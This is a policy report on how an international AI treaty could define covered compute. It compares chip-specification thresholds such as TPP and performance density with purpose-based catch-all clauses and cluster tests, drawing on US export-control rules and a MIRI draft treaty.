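# Specification-based and end-use-based definitions of treaty-covered compute

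## What a treaty definition of covered compute has to do

Since 2023, researchers and advocacy groups have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Most would regulate the hardware used to build AI systems, so their drafters have to define which hardware they mean. This report uses *covered compute* for the chips, machines or sites to which a treaty's obligations apply; "compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power and the equipment that supplies it. No such treaty is in force. The closest thing to a working model is the export controls the United States has applied to AI chips since October 2022, which identify hardware by its measured performance, its intended use, and the size of the group of chips it belongs to.

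### Why the proposals regulate hardware

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, a developer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks, with the parameters fixed. Both consist mainly of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of these floating-point operations (FLOP).

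Ordinary processors are too slow for this work at any serious scale, so developers use accelerators, also known as AI chips, which perform many multiplications at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally made for video games. Google's tensor processing units are another. The Nvidia H100, a GPU for data centres, has become the usual standard of comparison. A cluster is a group of accelerators that can work on one job because they share a building or a fast network. The size of the training run a cluster can complete depends on the number of chips, their speed and the running time.

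Drafters would rather limit what an AI system can do than how much computation is used to train it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) state this preference in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but note that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Drafters can limit computation instead, and it depends on AI chips that inspectors can find. These chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them.

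Very few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of eight proposals for such agreements, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a registry that tracks each chip by a unique identifier, from factory to destruction, to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of fissile material. Even without a treaty, the research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has already traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it estimates exist to the companies that own them. Enough chips remain untraced to matter, but no comparable inventory of algorithms or skilled researchers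 exists.

Compute becomes a worse substitute for ability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. If that continues, an ability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. Their draft therefore restricts research into better methods as well as hardware, and the research restriction is its most contested part. A treaty that regulated hardware alone would need a procedure for lowering its thresholds.

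### What follows once hardware is covered

Coverage can have heavy consequences. Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to give the inspectorate (the international body or foreign inspectors that check compliance) a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to keep the hardware at declared sites open to inspection. Nobody could move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Developers would need permission for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal. Owners of small, unconnected holdings would avoid nearly all of these rules. They could keep their chips anywhere, provided they did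 not combine them or use them for banned training.

The effect of the definition therefore depends almost entirely on its threshold. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10<sup>24</sup> operations. On the same assumptions, 1,600 would need about a week. A threshold of 1,600 would spare many universities and mid-sized firms from inspection, but it would also let any of them complete a forbidden run on undeclared machines before an inspector had reason to visit. A low enough threshold would cover hobbyists with gaming computers.

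Defining which kinds of chip to cover is similarly difficult. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. A chip's design also doesn't show whether its owner will use it for training or inference, since most accelerators can do both.

### Measuring a chip

To define hardware by performance, drafters need a unit. US regulators use *total processing performance*, or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau, BIS for short, is the US agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It reads:

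TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation has the form D = A × B + C. By industry convention it counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

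The H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so it corresponds to 495 MacTOPS:

TPP = 2 × 495 × 16 = 990 × 16 = 15,840

The version of the MIRI draft on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It uses exactly this number to define an H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues start from 989 trillion and get 15,824. The difference is trivial, but a treaty would have to choose one.

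Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length puts chips that work in different number formats on one scale. In an example from BIS, one chip performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and another performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Each has a TPP of 4,800, which is the main threshold in the US rule. When a chip supports several formats, the highest TPP counts. Speeds that a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data do not count.

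TPP is thus an upper limit on what a chip could do, and the Bureau of Industry and Security calculates it from the highest operation rate the manufacturer claims. It does not measure memory or network connections, which both affect how well a chip trains large models, and it does not depend on how anyone has used the chip. The bureau still requires applicants for AI-chip export licences to state the total TPP of each item, according to a copy of the rules from August 2026.

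### The list and the catch-all clause

Export-control law has long dealt with objects that can be harmless or dangerous depending on who has them. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a guide within the Export Administration Regulations, lists five facts for exporters to establish about a sale: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

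Controls based on what an item is use a list. The Commerce Control List describes controlled goods by their technical properties, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for each. The requirement applies to anyone who exports a listed item to one of those destinations, however innocent the buyer. Exporters must classify their own goods. They can ask BIS for a ruling, but a firm that misclassifies an item still needs the licence.

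A catch-all clause requires a licence even for goods on no control list when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or end user. Goods under US jurisdiction that match no entry on the list go into a residual category, EAR99, which most exporters can ship freely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions* nevertheless forbid anyone to knowingly export any item under the regulations, listed or not, to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use without a licence. The catch-all clause therefore reaches many more goods than the list, but it binds only exporters with the required knowledge, which US law defines more broadly than certainty. A separate prohibition bars US persons from servicing, financing or otherwise supporting certain weapons projects, even where the goods involved fall outside US jurisdiction.

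The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied both parts to AI hardware at once. It added certain advanced chips to the list and created an end-use control for items intended for a supercomputer in China, so US law treats the size of a machine as a kind of end use. The current text of that control, in the Bureau's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, applies in addition to the list and covers chips well outside the AI-chip entry.

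Export controls bind a seller at the moment of a sale, whereas a compute treaty would bind states, for as long as it lasted, with respect to chips already installed on their own territory. Each state would then have to bind its own companies through domestic law, as the United States did for the Chemical Weapons Convention with an implementing act in 1998. The list carries over fairly easily, because a chip's TPP doesn't depend on who measures it. The catch-all clause is harder to adapt because it depends on what a private exporter knew. Under a treaty, one government would have to establish what another government, or a laboratory under its protection, knew or intended.

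### Three tests for the same chip

From this legal material drafters can take three tests.

A *specification test* covers a chip if its measured properties pass a stated threshold, whoever owns it and whatever it is used for. A *purpose test* covers hardware if someone uses it, or is known to intend to use it, for a stated activity such as training AI models. A *cluster test* covers hardware if it belongs to a group of connected or co-located chips above a stated total size.

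The tests can give different results for identical chips. Suppose the specification test sets a TPP threshold of 4,800, the purpose test concerns AI model training, and the cluster test applies above 16 H100-equivalents.

| Hardware | Specification test | Purpose test | Cluster test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 in a hospital, reading X-rays with a finished model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
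| One H100 on which a student trains a small model | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 5,000 H100s in a data centre that only answers chatbot queries | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 200 linked chips, each with a TPP of 2,000, training a language model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

The last row is most likely to worry a treaty's inspectors. Each chip is far below the threshold, but the 200 together have a TPP of 400,000, or about 25 H100-equivalents. By contrast, the hospital in the first row would face declarations and inspections under the specification test even though it could not train anything of consequence.

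### Criteria for comparing them

*Predictability* is the degree to which a party can tell in advance what is covered. Companies need it to decide what to build and buy, and governments need it to write domestic law. Scher and colleagues observe that numerical caps are common in international agreements because they prevent disputes over what words mean. Their example is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

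*Verifiability* is the degree to which another party can check whether compute is covered. The operator of a data centre knows whether it is training a model, so a purpose test may be entirely predictable for the operator even though foreign inspectors struggle to confirm anything. Verifiability matters a great deal between rivals. Scher and colleagues expect that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

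*Evasion resistance* is the degree to which a definition prevents the banned activity from continuing outside it. It is separate from verifiability, which concerns whether violations can be detected. An owner who hides a thousand H100s in a warehouse breaks the treaty, whether or not anyone finds them. A manufacturer that designs a chip with a TPP of 4,700, below the threshold, does not break it, and neither does a developer who spreads a job over many small sites if the definition applies to each site separately. A treaty can prohibit some of these workarounds. The MIRI draft, for instance, forbids states to split up clusters to escape coverage. But such a clause depends on the owner's motive for splitting a cluster, so it reintroduces a purpose test.

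### Evidence in the absence of a treaty

As of December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement limiting compute. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November their leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work. In October, Salib was still arguing about how Washington might get Beijing to accept a deal on the pace of AI development (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026).

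The evidence on definitions therefore has to come from elsewhere. US export controls are the best source on how companies behave when a rule restricts some of their products but not others, because companies have had money at stake under these rules since 2022. The controls are less useful as evidence on verification, since China never accepted them and has no obligation to give the United States access to its data centres. The draft treaties do address access, but no government has negotiated one, and Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses.

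States have accepted limits and checks in older arms treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, a measured property, and its parties exchanged inventories of their large ships. The protocol on blinding laser weapons instead uses a definition based on purpose, prohibiting lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues remark that this wording would not stop anyone from testing such a device. These precedents apply only partly to AI chips, because warships and laser weapons never had a civilian market of millions of units.

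## Defining covered compute by chip specifications

A specification test relies on properties of a chip that stay the same whoever owns it. The manufacturer sets a chip's peak speed when it designs and makes the chip, publishes the figure on a data sheet, and sells the same model to many buyers. If a hospital sells its chips to a weapons laboratory, their total processing performance (TPP) stays the same. The Washington Naval Treaty could limit warships by displacement for a similar reason, since a ship's displacement does not depend on which navy sails it.

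### The case for a specification test

The main advantage of a specification test is that nobody has to find out what a chip's owner intends to do with it. In its response to public comments on its 2022 export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that China's policy of fusing military and civilian development had made it much harder for both officials and exporters to tell which sales would serve only civilian ends. Treaty inspectors would have the same difficulty judging end use in any state where government laboratories and private companies share data centres.

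Third parties can also measure a chip's performance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), US exporters who want lenient review of a licence to sell certain AI chips to China must have an independent American laboratory test every shipment. The laboratory tests a representative sample from each batch to confirm the performance figures in the licence application. An inspectorate could do the same with chips from a factory's output, without entering a data centre.

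Regulators can apply a specification test even where the designer's figures are missing or doubtful. Companies that fabricate or package chips for other firms often cannot check what a customer's design will do, so US rules make them presume that an advanced processor belongs to the most tightly controlled class. Under the version the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, they could overcome the presumption with performance figures from a designer the rules recognise as trustworthy, or by certifying that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, subject to conditions on who packages it and where. The fabricator can estimate the count by multiplying the area of the silicon by the maximum transistor density of its process. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

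A transistor count is cruder than TPP, since a large network chip may have billions of transistors and do no AI work, but the fabricator can calculate it from its own records. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

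Chip specifications also give other rules a unit of measurement, since TPP can be added across chips. The same November rule uses a total of 12 million TPP to define a significant supply of computing power from a data centre to certain foreign customers. Scher and Thiergart's study of how states could verify an AI agreement uses the US definition of an advanced chip.

### The October 2022 entry

Entry 3A090 of the US list covers advanced AI chips, including GPUs, tensor processing units, vision and text processors, reprogrammable logic chips and chips built for a single application. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a product out of the entry by calling it something else.

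The original version, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its total transfer rate to and from other chips, excluding working memory, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second across all its connections. The chip also had to score at least 4,800 on a forerunner of TPP that likewise multiplied speed by bit length. Both figures were based on the manufacturer's highest published claim, as TPP is. A chip also met the transfer-rate condition if its owner could program it to reach that rate.

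The transfer rate was a reasonable sign that a chip was meant for large training runs, because developers split such a run over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results. A chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting for the others.

Exporters told BIS that the arithmetic condition was difficult to apply because the rule did not define an "operation" and the industry had no consistent definition. One commenter pointed out that "bit-manipulation operations", which the notes included, could describe almost any data processing. Separate clauses covered analogue circuits and "primitive computational units" such as artificial neurons, which counted as 2N − 1 operations for each output calculated from N inputs. BIS conceded the ambiguity and considered publishing a practitioner's guide, but decided instead to simplify the definition with help from its technical advisory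 committee. The result was TPP, which counts only multiply-accumulate computations, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic.

The condition on link speed caused a bigger problem. The entry covered a chip only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could leave the arithmetic at full speed and avoid the entry by slowing the chip's links, as Nvidia did with versions of its leading chips for China. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned of chips outside the entry with nearly comparable ability to train AI models.

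### The October 2023 entry

BIS dropped the transfer rate when it rewrote the entry in October 2023, although it told one commenter in the same document that it was retaining this parameter.

BIS replaced it with *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a chip may contain several. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that manufacturers use in advanced processes.

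BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one large restricted chip with several smaller ones of equal combined power. Suppose a data-centre chip has a TPP of 4,800 and 800 square millimetres of advanced silicon, which gives it a density of 6. The manufacturer could divide the design into three chips, each with a TPP of 1,600 and a third of the area. If the entry used only a TPP threshold of 4,800, it would cover none of them, and a customer could buy three times as many chips. But each small chip still has a density of 6, above the entry's density threshold of 5.92, so the entry covers it. Dividing the design into six chips would avoid the control, because the entry covers nothing with a TPP below 1,600, but the customer would then have to link six times as many parts.

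The new entry has two tiers. The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers the most powerful data-centre chips. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips that a developer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. The thresholds below are written so that the ranges do not overlap.

| TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Upper |
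| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Lower |

A note to the entry excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centres. BIS explained that it did not want the entry to cover more and more consumer chips as they improved. Without the note, the second row of the table would cover many ordinary graphics cards, since they also use advanced silicon.

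Under the 2023 rule, exporters needed a licence to send upper-tier chips to China, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. For lower-tier chips, exporters could use an exception that required them to notify BIS before the first shipment and wait up to 25 days while US agencies reviewed the sale. The exception also applied to gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

Since 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the destinations and conditions of its chip export controls several times without changing the thresholds. By February 2025 upper-tier chips required a licence for every country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, removed that worldwide requirement and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The February 2025 entry has the same thresholds as the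 2023 one, and Morrison Foerster lists no change to them among the November revisions. Treaty drafters could likewise keep the chip definition separate, so that they can renegotiate what owners must do without reopening which chips are covered.

### Classifying particular chips

The H100 has a TPP of 15,840, more than three times the threshold of 4,800, so it belongs to the upper tier regardless of its density.

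The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. It falls outside the upper tier because its TPP is below 4,800 and its density is too low for that tier's other clause. The lower tier has one clause that starts at a TPP of 2,400, which the H20 would meet if it were a little over 1% faster, and another that starts at 1,600 but requires a density of at least 3.2. The H20 is therefore outside the entry, even though Nvidia sells it for data centres.

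Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card from 2022, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the circuits it uses for AI, which gives it a TPP of about 5,280. That puts it in the upper tier with the H100. The exclusion for chips not meant for data centres doesn't apply, because it covers only chips with a TPP below 4,800, although exporters can use the notification procedure. If Nvidia slowed the card by a tenth, its TPP would drop to about 4,750 and its density to about 7.8. The slower card would be outside the entry if Nvidia sold it only to gamers, but its density would put it in the upper tier if Nvidia advertised it for data centres.

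| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | about 19.5 | Upper tier |
| H20 | about 2,370 | about 2.9 | Outside the entry |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,280 | about 8.7 | Upper tier, exception available |
| RTX 4090 slowed by a tenth, for gamers | about 4,750 | about 7.8 | Outside the entry |
| The same slowed card, for data centres | about 4,750 | about 7.8 | Upper tier |

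The H20 result matters most for a treaty. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic performance, so a data centre with 33,000 H20s has nearly the same total as one with 5,000 H100s. If a treaty adopted the US entry as its only definition, the H20 data centre would contain no covered compute. The drafters could lower the thresholds to include the H20, but each reduction would also cover chips that each matter less, and more chip owners.

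### What the numbers capture and miss

TPP is an upper limit that assumes a chip's processing units never wait for data. In training they often do, because the chip must fetch the model's parameters and intermediate results from memory before it can work on them. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that faster memory lets developers train larger models, use their chips more efficiently, and run memory-intensive designs.

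Memory bandwidth can keep a chip such as the Nvidia H200 from reaching its peak speed. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a data-centre contractor's blog post, gives the H200's peak speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 4.8 trillion bytes per second. Since a 16-bit number takes up two bytes, the chip has to perform about 410 operations for every number it fetches to stay fully busy. Some training steps can reach this ratio because they multiply large blocks of numbers together and reuse each number many times, but memory bandwidth limits the speed of steps that use each number only once or twice.

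The H200's TPP comes to 15,832 on these figures, practically the same as the H100's, although the H200 has more and faster memory.

US regulators measure memory separately, under a third part of entry 3A090. It covers high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package, when suppliers sell that memory on its own or with a simple control chip. Once a manufacturer puts the memory in the same package as an AI processor, exporters classify the whole product by its TPP and density.

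The 2023 entry also leaves out the links between chips, because under the 2022 wording a manufacturer could avoid the controls by slowing the links. Two chips with the same TPP therefore have the same classification even if their link speeds differ, although a developer could build a large training cluster much more easily from the chip with faster links.

Performance density is a better measure of how advanced a chip is than of what its owner can do with it. It helps catch large chips that have been divided into small ones. However, a manufacturer can lower it, at some cost, by spreading the same circuits over a larger area of silicon, without reducing the chip's speed. Also, a chip made entirely with older, planar transistors has no applicable area, so the formula would divide by zero. On a literal reading, only the TPP threshold of 4,800 clearly applies to such a chip.

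### The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips

On 15 January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to export certain upper-tier chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it would deny them. The change applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the working memory that a processor reads from and writes to, and the total includes memory both inside and outside the chip's package. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

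The exporter must also meet conditions on supply, security and customers. For instance, the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that product sold for use in the United States. Applicants have to report the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity inside the package, bandwidth to other chips and peak power consumption, and explain any change in these specifications since the model's launch. Bandwidth to other chips is essentially the measure that BIS dropped from the list in 2023. BIS's definitions count all traffic with DRAM as either memory bandwidth or bandwidth to other chips, so an exporter cannot leave any of it out.

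The rule is evidence that one number was not enough to decide which covered chips can get a more lenient review, but it provides little evidence about which chips should be covered. BIS did not change entry 3A090, and the H200 remains in its upper tier. The limits also seem to have been set around particular products. Introl puts the MI325X at a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so manufacturers could not develop new chips to fit the limits.

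The 2026 rule combines two measurements better than the 2022 entry did. The 2022 entry left a chip uncontrolled if it was below *either* threshold, whereas the 2026 rule gives lenient review only to chips below *both*. An exporter therefore cannot qualify a chip with very fast memory by reducing its arithmetic performance. A treaty that defined covered compute by TPP and memory bandwidth could likewise cover any chip that exceeds either limit. Drafters would have to set the memory limit carefully, because a low one could cover chips that have fast memory for reasons unrelated to AI.

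### Peak speed and useful training speed

One objection to defining covered compute by chip specifications is that a legal definition should reflect how fast a chip trains models. Data sheets give a theoretical peak, and the fraction of it that a chip reaches in training depends on the model, the software and the number of chips working together. US export regulators have had this problem before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that the previous formula used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) overstated computers' scientific capability by as much as a factor of two.

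Supporters of a specification test can answer that a limit does not need a realistic performance figure. If the peak is an upper bound, a chip below the threshold cannot perform more arithmetic than the drafters allowed for, and they can set the threshold with typical losses in mind. To use measured training speed instead, the parties would have to agree on a model to train, the software and the size of the cluster. Software also improves after a chip is sold, so an update could push a chip over the threshold, and the test would lose the stability that is its main attraction.

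This answer addresses exaggeration but not ranking. If two chips have the same TPP but one has much faster memory, no TPP threshold will separate them. Drafters need another measured property, such as memory bandwidth, for which the 2026 rule gives a workable definition. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on TPP alone, but a weaker reason to abandon specifications, because memory bandwidth is as easy to publish and to test in a laboratory as arithmetic speed.

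### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

The exclusion for consumer chips raises a more serious objection. A specification test should give the same result for identical hardware, but the slowed gaming card in the example is either outside the entry or in its upper tier, depending on how Nvidia sells it. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public how to define more specifically which chips are not designed or marketed for data centres, but the February 2025 text still had the original phrase.

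The phrase brings back intent, but only the manufacturer's, which leaves evidence in brochures, price lists and product designs. Inspectors would not have to investigate the thousands of people who buy the card. The manufacturer's intent also affects coverage only below a TPP of 4,800. The United States can question a domestic manufacturer and penalise it for a false classification. Under a treaty, however, the manufacturer might belong to the government whose compliance is in doubt, and that government could describe any chip below 4,800 as a gaming product. A treaty could reduce this risk by presuming that every chip above the density threshold is meant for data centres until its manufacturer shows otherwise. US rules already impose such a presumption on fabricators and packagers.

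Drafters could instead remove the exclusion, but the treaty would then cover many home computers, whose owners the inspectorate has no good reason to visit. Another option is to build a physical difference into consumer and data-centre chips. In 2023 BIS asked for proposals for chips that owners could not combine in large numbers, which it could then exempt. In its example, up to 256 accelerators communicate quickly with one another, but their connection to anything outside the set is limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, with the keys in tamper-proof hardware. Owners could train small and medium models on such a set, but not the largest ones. If manufacturers could build these limits so that owners cannot remove them, drafters could replace the words about marketing with a property that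 a laboratory can test.

A chip's function can re-enter the definition when somebody builds the chip into a larger product. A companion entry on the US list covers computers and circuit boards that contain even one chip from entry 3A090. One commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian products in which the chip was incidental, but BIS refused because sellers could then evade the control by putting chips into larger products. However, BIS applies the companion entry only to general-purpose computers, a category in which it does not include network-security appliances or DNA sequencers. For a treaty, it would be simpler to count the chip wherever it is installed. The inspectors' register would then include some DNA sequencers, but a party could not reduce its declared total by putting accelerators in a different kind of product.

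## Defining covered compute by its intended use

Under a purpose test, coverage can change while the hardware stays the same. If a hospital stopped using its one H100 to read X-rays and began training models on it, the chip would become covered that day.

### The case for a purpose test

A treaty on AI development would be concerned with what developers do with chips. A company could use 5,000 H100s to answer chatbot queries one month and to train a more capable model the next. A definition based on chip specifications would treat both uses the same, so the treaty would have to restrict both or neither. A definition based on purpose would let drafters restrict only the training. The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies partly on purpose, because many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses.

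A purpose test also covers hardware that a list leaves out, such as the 200 slower linked chips in the earlier comparison. A manufacturer could not avoid the test by slowing a chip down, because the test has no speed threshold.

Purpose clauses also go out of date more slowly than numerical limits. BIS had to rewrite its chip entry a year after introducing it. The weapons clauses in US export law date from the early 1990s, before companies sold cloud computing or chips for neural networks, but BIS applied them to both in 2025 without amending the regulations.

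### Catch-all clauses since 1990

The White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1990), announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990. The United States already required licences for exports that might serve a nuclear weapons programme, and the initiative extended this requirement to missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Just after the Gulf War, the White House (1991) justified the new rules by citing Saddam Hussein's use of chemical weapons on Iraqi citizens and of Scud missiles on civilians.

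The initiative combined longer control lists with a catch-all clause. President George H. W. Bush's *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (1991) describes three regulations. The first raised the number of chemical-weapons ingredients under nearly worldwide control from 11 to 50, and the second required licences for certain equipment going to 28 destinations. The third, still a proposal when Bush wrote, would require a licence for any export if the exporter "knows or is informed by the United States Government" that it is destined for a chemical, biological or missile programme. It would also cover Americans who knowingly assisted such a programme without exporting anything.

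The nuclear clause is equally broad. In a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commerce and Foreign Trade* from the 2000s, it applies to any item under US export jurisdiction if "you know" that someone will use the item, directly or indirectly, in one of the listed nuclear activities.

The European Union's version is Article 4 of its dual-use regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). It applies to goods not on the EU's control list, and an exporter's duties under it depend on how much the exporter knows.

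| Exporter's position | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The authority has informed the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for a forbidden use | The exporter needs an authorisation |
| The exporter is aware that the goods are intended for a forbidden use | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation |
| The exporter has grounds for suspecting that the goods are or may be intended for a forbidden use | The exporter needs an authorisation only if its member state has adopted this rule |

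The forbidden uses are weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods, but not AI training.

According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 15 of the 27 member states have adopted the suspicion rule, Belgium has adopted it in two of its regions, and 11 have not adopted it, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. A company that only suspects a forbidden use therefore needs an authorisation in Sweden but not in the Netherlands. These states share a single regulation, courts and a customs territory, so coverage would probably vary at least as much under a compute treaty that let each party choose its own standard of knowledge.

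### What an exporter has to know

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines knowledge to include certainty, near-certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Investigators can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning others, so an exporter that deliberately avoids confirming its suspicions may have knowledge in the legal sense.

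The "high probability" standard has been in the export rules since 1996, according to Compliance and Enforcement, a New York University law blog. US anti-bribery law has used it since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents. In 2004, BIS proposed replacing "high probability" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, under which regulators would have judged exporters by what a sensible exporter would have concluded. The text in force in August 2026 still has the old wording, so regulators must show something about what the particular exporter was aware of.

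In its guidance on this standard, BIS tells exporters to start by looking for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a forbidden use, user or destination. Some of its examples are decades old, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, or a customer who declines installation that is included in the price. If there are no red flags, the exporter may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to check it. If there are, the exporter must inquire, and may go ahead if the inquiry explains them. Otherwise it should refrain from the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application, because going ahead risks a finding that it had knowledge.

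The guidance also forbids *self-blinding*, or cutting off information that would normally reach the firm. BIS's example is a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the product. Such a policy does not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a harsher penalty.

It is harder to establish what a company knows, because different employees know different things. Export Law Blog, discussing a case against the firm Amplifier Research, notes that the legal definition of knowledge does not address when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. BIS's guidance addresses this by warning that a firm may be liable for what one employee knows, and that failing to pass such information to senior officials could count as self-blinding. But the guidance also states that it does not change or interpret the regulations.

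BIS can avoid disputes over what a company knew by telling it directly, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. The company then needs the licence whatever it believes about the customer. The H20, which falls outside the US chip entry, came under control in this way. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government had told it that exporting the H20 to China required a licence, and that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter was quick to issue, but a letter of this kind binds only its recipient, and competitors may not know what it contains.

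### The policy statement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the previous administration's worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The same day it issued its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which explains when the existing catch-all clauses could apply to AI training. The statement was the closest US regulators had come to a purpose test for AI training.

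The statement begins with BIS's finding that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS identified these chips by reference to the upper tier of its control list, so the purpose test depended on a specification test to identify the main hardware at issue.

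BIS then described three activities that might require a licence:

- A company exports or transfers chips to any party, such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for or on behalf of a party headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country.
- Someone transfers chips that a cloud provider or similar party already holds, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training. US law counts a change in the end use or end user as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks.
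- A US person provides support, or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that the work will be used for such training or may assist it.

Under the clause on chips already held, a data centre that bought its chips lawfully could later need a licence because it took on a new customer. A treaty would need a similar clause, since most of the hardware it covered would already have an owner. The clause on US persons applies to people, so it could cover an American engineer who helps with a training run abroad.

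Training a model for a Chinese company was not enough by itself to require a licence, although the three descriptions, read alone, suggest that it was. Under the sentence that introduces them, the catch-all controls also require knowledge that "the AI model will be used for" weapons of mass destruction or for a military-intelligence use or user. BIS's footnote to the description of cloud providers likewise cites the existing military-intelligence control.

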